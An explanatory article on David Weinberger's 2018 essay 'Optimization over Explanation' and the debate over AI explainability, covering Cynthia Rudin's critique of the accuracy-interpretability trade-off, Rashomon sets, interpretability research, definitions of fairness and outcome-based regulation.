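# David Weinberger's "Optimization over Explanation": the case against requiring AI to explain itself

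## Who David Weinberger is and what he argued in 2018

"Optimization over Explanation" is an essay by the writer David Weinberger on how the public should keep artificial intelligence under control. Weinberger, then a senior researcher at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, published it on Medium in late January 2018. A shorter version ran in Wired under the title "Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency". Weinberger argued that rules requiring AI systems to explain their decisions, which many people wanted at the time, could make the systems worse at their work. He thought the public should instead decide what each system is for, limit what it may do to achieve that purpose, and look at the results.

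Machine learning means building a program by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. In a later essay for Aeon, Weinberger illustrates this with software that reads handwritten numerals. A traditional programmer would tell the computer that a 1 is an upright line and an 8 is a small circle on top of a larger one. With machine learning, developers supply thousands of correctly labeled images, and the system finds which arrangements of pixels tend to go with which number.

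A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A loan-scoring system that weighs thousands of details of a person's spending is a black box even to the bank that runs it. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. An example is a scorecard that gives a loan applicant two points for a steady job and one for each year without a missed payment, and approves anyone who reaches six. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For example, a second program might rerun a rejected loan application many times, changing one detail each time, find that a higher income leads to approval, and report "income too low". That report may not match what the model did. Weinberger uses "explicability" for a system's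 capacity to have its conclusions explained to people, which most researchers call "explainability".

Weinberger is a philosopher by training. He is not the machine-learning researcher Kilian Weinberger. According to the podcast Hidden Forces, he earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto and taught college from 1980 to 1986, while also writing gags for the comic strip "Inside Woody Allen". He later worked in marketing, advised presidential campaigns about the internet, and co-wrote *The Cluetrain Manifesto*. He lists posts at Berkman Klein from 2004 and as a writer-in-residence at Google for several periods between 2018 and 2024. He started at Google in mid-2018, some months after the essay. Weinberger (2019) cheerfully admitted in *Learning AI by doing* that he made every stupid mistake possible when he tried to train a small machine-learning system himself while there.

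### The argument

The two texts came out four months before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, began to apply in May 2018. Scholars were already quarrelling over whether that law created a right to explanation, meaning a person's legal claim to learn how a machine had reached a decision about them. The notice that Weinberger's own centre posted, Berkman Klein Center's *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (2018), presents the Wired piece as an op-ed and sends readers to Medium for the longer version. The reasoning goes like this:

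1. Some machine-learning models are accurate and also too complex for people to explain.
2. Insisting on explanations may therefore cost accuracy, since developers would have to give up or simplify those models.
3. Explanations are tools, which people want for the sake of certain ends.
4. Other tools can serve those ends.
5. So the public should set a system's goals and constraints and then check its results.

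In Weinberger's scheme, an optimization goal is the measurable result that designers build a system to maximize or minimize, such as the number of road deaths. A constraint is a limit the system must stay within, such as a bound on unequal outcomes between groups. An outcome audit is a check of the results against both, without examining the system's inner workings.

Weinberger's argument relies heavily on his claim about complexity, and the news site Quartz quoted his reason for it when reporting on the long essay. When people build a model by hand, they limit the variables to a number they can keep in mind. A machine-learning model doesn't have that limit, so it can predict, for instance, the probability of a medical condition and still be too complex to reduce to anything a person could understand. Simplifying the model to make it explainable would then discard the complexity and nuance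 that were the reason for using it.

In *The search for explanations*, a column for the trade magazine KMWorld dated 22 January, Weinberger (2018) looks further into why an explanation might be missing. He tells of a friend, "Tim", who passed a medical examination at 46 and had a serious heart attack three months later. Looking at the same data afterward, the cardiologist could see what to treat. Weinberger says explanations of this kind usually pick out a "but-for" cause, such as the nail without which a tire would not have gone flat. The flat tire also depended on rubber being softer than iron and on the invention of pneumatic tires, but nobody mentions those, because people ask for explanations when something abnormal happens and want to hear about the unusual fact. A machine-learning system's prediction may not depend on any such fact. The system might calculate a 73 percent chance of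 a heart attack within five years from a particular combination of thousands of variables, and changing any one of them would hardly change the figure.

This is a different problem from secrecy, since a hospital could publish every number inside such a model and the patient would still not have an explanation. The column does not establish that a shorter list of risk factors would have predicted the heart attack less well, and its argument that simpler models would be less accurate depends on that. If an equally accurate simple model exists for a task, the only drawback of demanding an explanation is the work of finding that model.

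Weinberger used road deaths to illustrate the supposed harm of requiring explanations when he spoke at the Data Summit conference in Boston that spring. *Cracking Open AI's "Black Box" Versus Keeping the Lid Shut* (McKendrick, 2018) reports that he asked the audience to imagine a driverless car that veers off course and kills its occupant. The family wants an explanation, but there may be none to give, because thousands of cars are communicating with one another and with other black boxes, such as weather systems. He then asked them to suppose that driverless cars had cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 5,000, and that requiring every car to be fully explicable would raise the number to 12,000. Would people accept 5,000 extra deaths a year for that? (The difference between the figures McKendrick gives is actually 7,000, so there is an error somewhere.) These hypothetical numbers illustrate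 how many lives would be at stake if explicability did degrade driving that much, but they are not evidence that it does.

If requiring explanations does not make AI less accurate, the rest of Weinberger's argument is less urgent but still holds, because his claim that explanations are tools doesn't depend on that trade-off. Someone could think that simple models predict as well as complex ones and still prefer to regulate self-driving cars by their accident records. Someone who believes explanations do reduce accuracy could also gladly accept that loss in a criminal court.

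Quartz's examples best show what governing by results would look like. They include whether a self-driving car is optimized for speed or safety, and whether it should save one life if that means losing two. People can argue about those questions, and regulators can settle them, without expert knowledge of neural networks. Weinberger wanted the argument to be about what society wants from a system and, in his words, "what are we willing to give up to get it". Quartz grouped him with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, as someone who expects machines to keep making mistakes and would rather study the trend of their decisions than examine each one. It described the opposing camp as people who think algorithms can be perfected. That seems unfair, because a person who expects errors has, if anything, more reason to ask how a particular one happened. Quartz acknowledged that some failures,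 such as NASA's loss of a satellite, call for an explicit account, and thought the proposal worked better for public-facing products and services.

### What he concedes

Weinberger's position is milder than the Wired headline. He grants that explanations help developers debug their systems, and he accepts that optimization alone is not enough. A traffic system could reduce total deaths but leave most of the remaining ones in a single part of town, the sort of result the constraints are meant to prevent. In Boston he admitted that agreeing on priorities would be hard, since people may want different goals. By September, in a post the Berkman Klein Center announced as *Playing with AI Fairness* (2018), he was describing what users want to count as fair as one of the hardest questions AI raises. In a 2019 interview with Irish Tech News he said that "of course" people will sometimes want their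 AI to be understandable. He objected to treating transparency as a universal remedy, because he saw it as "a tool, not an end in itself".

The essay is a little at odds with a paper written two months earlier for a Berkman Klein working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. Weinberger was one of the group's ten named members. In the paper, *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (November 2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues concluded that AI systems can and should meet a standard of explanation similar to the one the law sets for humans. They thought this generally feasible, if sometimes onerous.

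They could be so confident because they asked for less than one might expect. They defined an explanation as a description, in human terms, of how a decision-maker took certain inputs and reached a certain conclusion. It should let an observer tell how much a particular input influenced the output. This doesn't require following the flow of bits through the machine, just as questioning a witness doesn't require tracing signals through neurons. To learn whether race played a part in a refused loan, an investigator can resubmit the application with only the race altered and see whether the answer changes.

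Probing the heart-attack model in the same way would probably show only that no single factor decided the prediction, which is true but of little use to Weinberger's patient. The method may still give a court what it needs if the court wants to know about one forbidden factor. Much of the apparent conflict between the two documents depends on whether one is thinking of the patient or the court.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues were closer to Weinberger on the trade-off itself. They acknowledged that a demand for explanation might lead developers to reject a better solution because nobody could reduce it to a set of factors that humans understand. If the unexplained version made fewer errors overall, they wrote, society might prefer just to monitor it and make sure that the errors did not fall on protected groups. But they added that statistics about a system's overall performance cannot assign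 blame or innocence for a particular decision, a limit that applies directly to Weinberger's proposal.

### From "alien knowledge" to "Beautiful Particulars"

Weinberger had been working toward this position for at least a year. In April 2017 he published a long piece titled "Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand". In *Alien knowledge*, the blog post announcing it, Weinberger (2017) said that machine learning was proving more accurate than people in some situations by "thinking" in ways people cannot follow, and that knowing the world might require giving up on understanding it. The designer Josh Clark (2017), in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*, quotes Weinberger as writing that the machines may be closer to the truth "than we humans ever could be". None of these statements proposes a policy, but Weinberger (2017) hinted at one a month later in a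 footnote to a blog post, where he remarked that people may not care about opacity if the result is a law that achieves the social goals they want, including equal treatment of taxpayers regardless of race.

The 2018 essay added a policy proposal, which Weinberger incorporated into his book *Everyday Chaos* (2019). The table of contents on his site for the book lists a coda titled "Optimization over Explanation" to the second chapter, "Inexplicable Models". The book is more broadly about prediction and how people think the future comes about. *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019), the Berkman Klein Center's notice for one excerpt, says that using the new tools means giving up the insistence on always understanding how things happen.

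In a November 2021 Aeon essay, Weinberger moved from policy to metaphysics. The essay imagines DeepMetab, a model that predicts how the human body responds so well that doctors and hypochondriacs alike bring it their questions, although nobody understands how it arrives at its answers. People could see this inexplicability as a drawback they accept for the sake of useful output, which is roughly the attitude of the 2018 argument, with its talk of what society is willing to give up. Or they could see the inexplicability as itself a truth: the model works because it relates more and finer details than any human generalization can, and the world really is that complicated. Weinberger favours the second view. Weinberger (2021), in *Dust Rising*, reports that about a dozen people besides his editor and a friend read drafts, and that none of them entirely agreed.

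*A Plea for Inexplicability* (Weinberger 2023), a short article in the journal Sociologica, is Weinberger's fullest statement of the view and his friendliest to the other side. He compares himself to someone who wants to preserve the wilds and has nothing against eco-friendly housing. He calls research that makes models more interpretable "remarkable work" and a powerful weapon against bias, which machine learning tends toward when left alone because its data reflect society's biases. He only doubts that such research will always be enough as models grow more complex, and he points to other methods. Testing a model with altered inputs can reveal certain kinds of bias without showing what introduced them, and developers can adjust a model's settings toward fairer outcomes without necessarily knowing how the adjustment works.

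Besides this practical advice, Weinberger makes a much bigger claim, that inexplicability is a property of the universe and explicability is not. He argues that things are explicable only in the way that things are edible, in relation to creatures with certain needs. The comparison is a good one, but being inedible also depends on who is eating, so by the same reasoning inexplicability ought to be a relation between the world and human minds. He comes close to saying so a few pages later, where he calls it "the human condition". He also concedes that a thing can be inexplicable just because nobody has yet found the intelligible explanation. This matters for the 2018 argument because a regulator examining a black box has no obvious way to tell whether its complexity comes from the world or from the developers' not having looked for something simpler.

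MIT Press set a release date of 3 November 2026 for Weinberger's newest book, *Beautiful Particulars*. The book continues the Aeon essay's theme that AI succeeds by attending to tiny differences, and that this is changing how people think about themselves and the world. Harvard Square's announcement of his bookshop talk a week later, *David Weinberger at Harvard Book Store*, lists morality, free will, creativity, causality and knowledge among the book's topics, but not rules about explainability. The closest topic it mentions is the puzzle of why an AI's own reasons for saying the earth is round are so different from the evidence it gives someone.

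## Whether requiring explanations makes AI less accurate

Weinberger's claim about accuracy depends on how a complex model combines its inputs. A scorecard gives each detail about a person a fixed number of points. In a large machine-learning model, the effect of one detail can depend on many others. A resting pulse of 80 might barely change the prediction for one patient but change it considerably for another who sleeps badly and has recently lost weight. A thousand variables form 499,500 pairs and far more combinations of three or more, too many for anyone to keep in mind. If developers cut the thousand variables to ten, they lose whatever the other 990 added to the prediction.

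How much accuracy a model loses by using fewer variables depends on the data. In medical records, for example, a patient's weight, waist measurement and blood sugar carry some of the same information, so a model that has one of them may gain little from the others. If most of the variables overlap like this, a model with ten may be almost as accurate as one with a thousand. So Weinberger's reasoning makes a loss plausible, but people have to measure its size for each task.

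### Interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and disclosure

"We make AI stupider if we want to make it more explicable," Weinberger told his Boston audience, according to McKendrick, and he expected worse diagnoses and more traffic deaths as a result. His claim doesn't distinguish between several things that a law could require. A law could make developers use an interpretable model, let them keep a black box if they add a post-hoc explanation, or make them disclose the model, for example by handing its code and settings to a regulator.

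Only a rule that requires interpretable models directly limits what developers may build. A bank that has to send each rejected applicant a computed list of reasons can keep its model and make the same predictions. Disclosing details of the model doesn't change its predictions either, though it may reveal a trade secret.

In Weinberger's driverless-car example, full explicability raises road deaths from 5,000 a year to 12,000. A rule requiring explanations would cause those 7,000 extra deaths only if it forced carmakers to install a simpler driving system. A rule that made them store sensor records and reconstruct each fatal crash afterward would not change how the cars drive. The explicable cars still prevent 28,000 deaths a year, four fifths as many as the black-box cars. The numbers are made up, and if Weinberger had chosen 5,100 deaths instead of 12,000, many people would probably prefer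 the explicable cars.

Supporters of explanation can't just rely on post-hoc methods, though, because these may give the wrong reasons. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a prominent critic of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that if an explanation matched a black box in every case, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the black box. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases.

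An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple statistical model of COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this was a mistake. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model imitating COMPAS can use race to reproduce many of the scores even if COMPAS never uses it. Explanations of image recognition have a similar problem. One common method highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the output, and Rudin prints a case in which the highlights for "Siberian husky" look essentially the same as those for "transverse flute".

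Later research has made this worry more serious. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of social emotion using the standard statistics of the time. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against rival explanations. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) call the usual post-hoc explanations "insincere-by-design" and think they are often worth very little to legislators.

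This helps Weinberger's case. A regulator who insists on explanations that are true to the model may have to require an interpretable model, which is the only requirement that could reduce accuracy. A court that only wants to know about race doesn't need one, because resubmitting an application with the race changed tests the black box itself rather than an imitation of it.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

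Rudin replies that interpretable models usually lose little or no accuracy in the decisions people worry about most. She calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth". She defines an interpretable model as one whose form developers restrict so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know, for instance that a predicted risk should never fall as a certain measurement rises. With tables of data, this often means using few variables, since people can handle only about seven things at once.

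She makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and past arrests. On such data, she says, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables, or a short list of if-then rules, provided that analysts have prepared the data well. She did not rule out that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, but by 2018 she hadn't come across such a task in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

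Rudin argues that much of the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability had no data behind it. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* illustrates the trade-off with a chart that David Gunning presented at a conference of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The chart shows deep networks as the most accurate and least understandable method, and decision trees as the least accurate and most understandable. Rudin criticizes a similar chart in a DARPA funding announcement because its axes have no units and it wasn't based on an experiment. She also doubts that comparing methods on one fixed dataset is fair, because in practice analysts look at a model's results, correct the data and try again.

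Rudin learned this from New York City's power grid, where she helped predict which parts would fail. The records included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent, but readable models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about its origins, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In an August 2026 interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin called her first attempt with a black box "a disaster" because it recommended repairs that made no sense. Once she showed the engineers simple models, they helped her fix both the models and the data, and the predictions became more accurate than those of any of the black boxes.

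The story is good evidence that being able to read a model can improve accuracy, the opposite of what Weinberger feared. It's weaker evidence that the final model should be a readable one, because once the engineers had corrected the data, they could have trained a black box on it that might have done as well or slightly better. Rudin could answer that nobody would have found the errors without the readable models.

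Rudin reports that a machine-learned list of three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product used by courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Such errors can make a complex model less accurate in a courthouse than it was in a laboratory. Rudin suspects that courts keep buying such products partly because no company could charge much for three rules that anyone can read.

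A simple form doesn't guarantee a good explanation, however. Someone who follows a case down a decision tree may collect a dozen conditions when two were enough to determine the answer. *No silver bullet* objects to the models that Rudin favors because explanations that people read off them by hand can contain any number of redundant features. It proposes having a program compute an explanation that is correct and contains nothing redundant, which programs can do very efficiently for decision trees and rule lists.

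Rudin's examples come from her own projects and field, so a broader test is useful. Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens ran a wide range of models on nearly 100 representative datasets. According to INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), they could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy about 70 percent of the time. This conflicts with a general rule that explicability makes AI stupider. But in the other 30 percent or so, requiring explanations would have reduced accuracy, and a count of datasets doesn't show how serious the resulting errors would be. A missed tumor matters more than a slightly worse guess about shoppers. The researchers advise companies to find out whether a black box is worth its risks before they adopt it, which seems right, and a regulator could ask for evidence that they have done so.

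### Why noisy data favor simple models

Experiments like these persuaded fewer people than Rudin had hoped, and she told Scallan that she turned to mathematics because a proof is harder to argue with. The proofs concern the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many quite different models can fit the same data about equally well.

Let L(f) be the loss of a model f, a measure of its errors on the data, and let f* be the model with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is then

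R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε},

that is, every model whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best. Under suitable assumptions, *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler and still accurate model exists. One can picture every possible model as a point in space, with similar models close together. If the Rashomon set is big enough to contain a whole ball of points, and simple models are spread densely enough through the space, at least one of them has to lie inside the ball. Its loss is then within ε of the best.

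Noise makes the Rashomon set larger. Two people with identical records may leave prison on the same day, and the police may arrest only one of them again. No model can predict that difference. Suppose that without such accidents a complex model would be wrong 5 percent of the time and a simple one 10 percent. If chance reverses a fraction ρ of the outcomes, an error rate e becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. With ρ at 30 percent, the two models are wrong 32 and 34 percent of the time, so the gap shrinks from five points to two. If ε is three points and the complex model is the best available, the noise brings the simple model into the set. A developer who tests both on 400 people may not notice the gap, because luck alone typically shifts each measured error rate by about two points.

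Semenova and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, also consider how analysts respond to noisy data. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more between samples, so a complex model is more likely to fit accidents of the sample. Analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler models. A larger fraction of the models in that smaller class performs close to the best, and the analyst may be able to pick an even simpler one from among them. For ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, Semenova and colleagues prove that adding noise to the inputs has the same effect as a penalty and enlarges this fraction.

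*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states two conditions for the argument. The data must be noisy enough, and simple functions must be able to approximate the complex ones well. Predicting rearrest or loan default probably meets both conditions. Recognizing what is in a photograph often doesn't meet either, since people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a husky, and no short formula over pixels comes close to recognizing one.

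The margin ε matters too, because a difference that is negligible for one purpose can be large for another. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so the annual difference of 7,000 deaths between Weinberger's two kinds of car amounts to less than one death for every 400 million miles. Two driving systems could look equally good in any ordinary test of accuracy and still differ by thousands of deaths a year, so "nearly as accurate" may not be good enough where errors are rare and fatal.

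The Rashomon effect also complicates explanation. Rudin points out that a variable can be important in one good model and irrelevant in another. A bank might refuse an applicant because of a low income. With a different but equally accurate model, it might refuse the same person because of a short credit history. Each reason would be true of its model, but the applicant would learn little from either about who repays loans.

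### Where complex models do better

Rudin herself grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. The gap is wider in language, where no list of rules that a person could read translates a contract or writes software as a large language model does. Outside these fields, *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* rejects the idea of allowing only interpretable models in high-risk settings, arguing that they cannot adequately represent many real problems, though it warns that flexible models tend to overfit, meaning they learn accidents of the training data. Babic and Cohen scorn post-hoc explanations, but they also think that interpretable models do lose performance in some cases, including in medicine.

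Weinberger's own examples differ on this point. A driverless car has to recognize pedestrians and cyclists in camera images, and requiring that system to be fully interpretable could plausibly lead to deaths. His patient with the unexpected heart attack is closer to the cases Rudin discusses, because the data come from a medical examination and each item means something to a doctor. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) mention a stroke model that matches the most accurate algorithms and is as easy to read as the scoring sheets doctors already use. They accept that some explainable methods perform worse and want people to judge case by case whether the loss in performance is acceptable.

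Cinà and colleagues also dispute the common argument that doctors should accept black boxes that pass trials, just as they prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. They reply that medicine treats complex tools differently. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, for example, because someone has to recognize how it can fail. They add that developers discard most medical models before any trial, after explainability techniques show that the models are clinically implausible. They give no count, but even a modest number of such cases would mean that explanations sometimes protect accuracy.

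In medicine, a prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it sensibly. Suppose a black box detects 90 of 100 cases of a disease, but doctors are unsure what its warnings rest on and act on only 70 percent of them, so 63 patients get treatment. If an interpretable model detected only 85 cases but doctors acted on 80 percent of its warnings, 68 patients would get treatment. These numbers are invented, as Weinberger's are, and the effect could go the other way. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that users tend to prefer explanations that confirm what they already believe, so an explanation might also lead a doctor into a mistake. But a regulator who compares only how many cases each model detects is measuring the wrong thing. This argument for interpretable models doesn't apply to fully driverless cars, because nobody reads the output before the car acts on it.

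### Whether large networks must stay incomprehensible

People wouldn't have to choose between a complex model and a simpler one if they could understand large networks as they are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that such understanding is much closer than his field believed.

Researchers had long thought that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons, the small units that make up a network, when they have too few neurons to keep the concepts separate. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now thinks that he and others misread these cases. He blames flaws in the design of early networks and weak tools for studying them. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design of one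 old image model, with no change in its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

In language models, which are the harder test, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons in 2023, by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that roughly 90 percent of the units he counts have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single function.

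Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Nanda's team had already given up on ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more practical problems.

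Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent probably measure different things. Researchers can know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how millions of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that the role of combinations of neurons is an open question.

Even if Cammarata is right, a doctor who could read every neuron in the heart-attack model might find only that thousands of small influences added up to 73 percent. The doctor would then understand the model but still have no short reason to give the patient. But Weinberger's stronger suggestion, that people cannot understand such models at all, looks much less plausible than it did in 2018. If progress in interpreting models continues, engineers and auditors could learn a good deal about a model without making it simpler or less accurate.

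Some scientists expect his prediction to come true in their own field. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the physicist Mario Krenn thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, and he finds this unacceptable. He hopes that new tools, perhaps also AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried teaching people instead, by having chess grandmasters solve positions chosen to convey concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without explaining them in words. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind the program's moves, though it was hard to judge how completely.

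## Governing AI by its goals and results

Weinberger proposes governing AI by its goals and results, which doesn't require anyone to understand how the models work. Elected bodies, or regulators who answer to them, would decide what each kind of system is for. They would rank its goals, because the goals will conflict, and add constraints. Companies would have to disclose what they optimized their systems for and what results the systems produce. If a system missed its goals or broke a constraint, its developers would have to adjust it until it complied.

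Weinberger suggested that the public might want self-driving cars to reduce deaths first, then injuries, then environmental harm, then travel time. He compared such choices to the 55 mph speed limit, which Congress imposed in 1974 to save fuel during an oil crisis and repealed in 1995. The limit made trips longer but saved gasoline and probably lives, and people could debate whether that tradeoff was worthwhile without knowing how an engine works.

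Weinberger wanted democratic bodies to make these choices because the choices are about what a society values, and companies have interests of their own. If a carmaker's buyers will pay for shorter journeys, it has a reason to accept slightly more danger to cyclists, who aren't its customers. Even a well-meaning carmaker would be deciding how much a stranger's safety is worth, and voters couldn't remove it for deciding badly.

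A ranking is harder to apply than it sounds. Taken strictly, it favors a car that causes one death fewer than another, whatever the injuries, emissions and delays. A fleet that never exceeded 15 mph would kill very few people, so it would win, and travel time would matter only as a tiebreaker. The repeal of the 55 mph limit suggests that the public doesn't want this. A regulator would probably have to use weights instead, and tell carmakers to minimize something like

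D + aI + bE + cT,

where D is deaths, I is serious injuries, E is tons of carbon dioxide and T is hours of travel. If a is 0.05, twenty serious injuries count as much as one death. Suppose one driving system would lead to 5,000 deaths and 200,000 serious injuries a year, and another to 5,500 deaths and 180,000 injuries, with no other differences. The strict ranking favors the first. With the weight, the first scores 15,000 and the second 14,500, so the second wins. Few politicians would enjoy publishing c, the number of deaths they would accept to save an hour of travel, though every speed limit implies one.

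### What a constraint decides

An invented example shows how much the wording of a constraint matters. Suppose self-driving cars cut a country's road deaths from 37,000 a year to 5,000, but a group that makes up 13 percent of the population now suffers 40 percent of the deaths, up from 13 percent. Suppose also that engineers can return the group's share to 13 percent only with a system that causes 6,000 deaths a year.

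| | Before | Fewest deaths | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group (13%) | 4,810 | 2,000 | 780 |
| Everyone else (87%) | 32,190 | 3,000 | 5,220 |
| Total | 37,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |

The system with the fewest deaths would satisfy a constraint that no group may end up less safe than before, since it cuts the group's deaths by more than half. But each member of the group would still be about four and a half times as likely to die as anyone else. A constraint requiring equal risk would rule that system out. Compared with that system, equal risk would mean 1,220 fewer deaths in the group each year but 2,220 more among everyone else. A legislature could also choose a constraint in between, such as that no group may face more than twice the risk of the others, which would limit this group to about 23 percent of the deaths.

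An auditor can check any of these rules by counting, but a legislature can't choose among them that way. The example also depends on 6,000 deaths being the lowest total possible with equal shares, which is hard to establish without knowing why the group suffers more. If the cause is cameras that work badly on poorly lit streets, better cameras might protect the group without causing more deaths among other people.

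Weinberger took up a version of this problem in September 2018 in *Playing with AI Fairness*, a post for People + AI Research, the Google group where he was writer-in-residence. A mortgage lender, 30 percent of whose applicants are women, asks five experts what would be fair, and gets five answers:

- The lender should ignore sex and hold everyone to the same standard, such as a 60 percent chance of repayment.
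- It should set separate thresholds, perhaps 60 percent for men and 30 percent for women, because past bias makes women look like worse risks than they are.
- Women should get 30 percent of the loans.
- Men and women who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan.
- The system should be right about men and women equally often, counting both approvals and refusals.

These definitions can conflict even when a system makes no mistakes. In an invented example, 700 men and 300 women apply for loans, and 490 of the men and 150 of the women would repay. A perfect system approves those 640 people, which satisfies the last two experts, but women then get only 23 percent of the loans. To reach 30 percent, the lender would have to approve 60 women who won't repay or refuse 140 men who would.

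In his post, Weinberger leaves the choice of a definition of fairness to people and doesn't say which is best. In *Posts from inside Google* (2018), a page on his blog, he wrote that fairness had been useful as a moral idea because it was "vague enough to allow our intuition to guide us". Machine learning would force people to be specific, and he expected "a big mess". This is a difficulty for his scheme, since legislators may be able to pass a law against unfair lending only because they don't have to agree on what "unfair" means. But a lender's system will apply some definition anyway, and under his scheme the public would at least find out which.

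### When a system hits the wrong marks

Weinberger thought a system that is "hitting its marks" doesn't need to be explained, which is plausible if the marks are the right ones. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Among patients with scores high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of this group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

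The program predicted costs well, as its developers had asked, and was about equally accurate for both races. An audit that checked it only against its stated goal would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing its scores with the patients' actual health. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and costs, the bias fell by 84 percent.

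This partly supports Weinberger. The researchers found a serious injustice from the program's results, without having to trace how it combined its inputs. They did have to know that it predicted costs, the sort of fact his scheme would make companies disclose. But they also had to doubt that costs were the right goal, and a regulator who had approved that goal might not have questioned it.

Three months after the essay came out, Weinberger heard a more basic objection in a talk by the researcher Ben Green about algorithms in criminal justice. According to Weinberger's notes in *Posts from inside Google*, which he warns may misreport what people said, Green pointed out that judges weigh deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and the need to keep dangerous people off the streets when sentencing. COMPAS, the program that predicts rearrest, addresses only the last of these. A court that relies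 on it gives that purpose more weight, although nobody has debated the change.

Green also worried that people debating how to make risk scores fair stop discussing whether courts should jail people before trial, even though 71 percent of voters in New York supported ending that for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. He mentioned evidence that cutting food stamps increases reoffending, a problem that adjusting a risk score would not address. Green answered "Roughly, yes" when Weinberger asked whether he meant that such tools drive out meaningful change and that people shouldn't use them.

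Weinberger's scheme would supply the public debate that Green found missing if legislators began by asking what sentencing is for. But they seem more likely to begin with a prediction tool and ask what it should minimize, because rearrests are easier to count than retribution. Green's Kentucky example also suggests that auditors should look beyond the software. After the state made risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions, judges released only slightly more people before trial, and the effect shrank as they returned to their old habits.

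Wang, Kapoor and colleagues go further than Green in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They consider a system illegitimate by default if it predicts a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction, unless its developer can show how it avoids a list of recurring flaws. This covers risk scores in court and would cover many loan and hiring systems, but not self-driving cars, which don't make that sort of decision about anyone. Self-driving cars, Weinberger's favorite example, are therefore an easy case for his scheme. Almost everyone agrees that cars should kill fewer people, but people disagree about what a prison sentence should achieve.

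### Repairing a system that nobody understands

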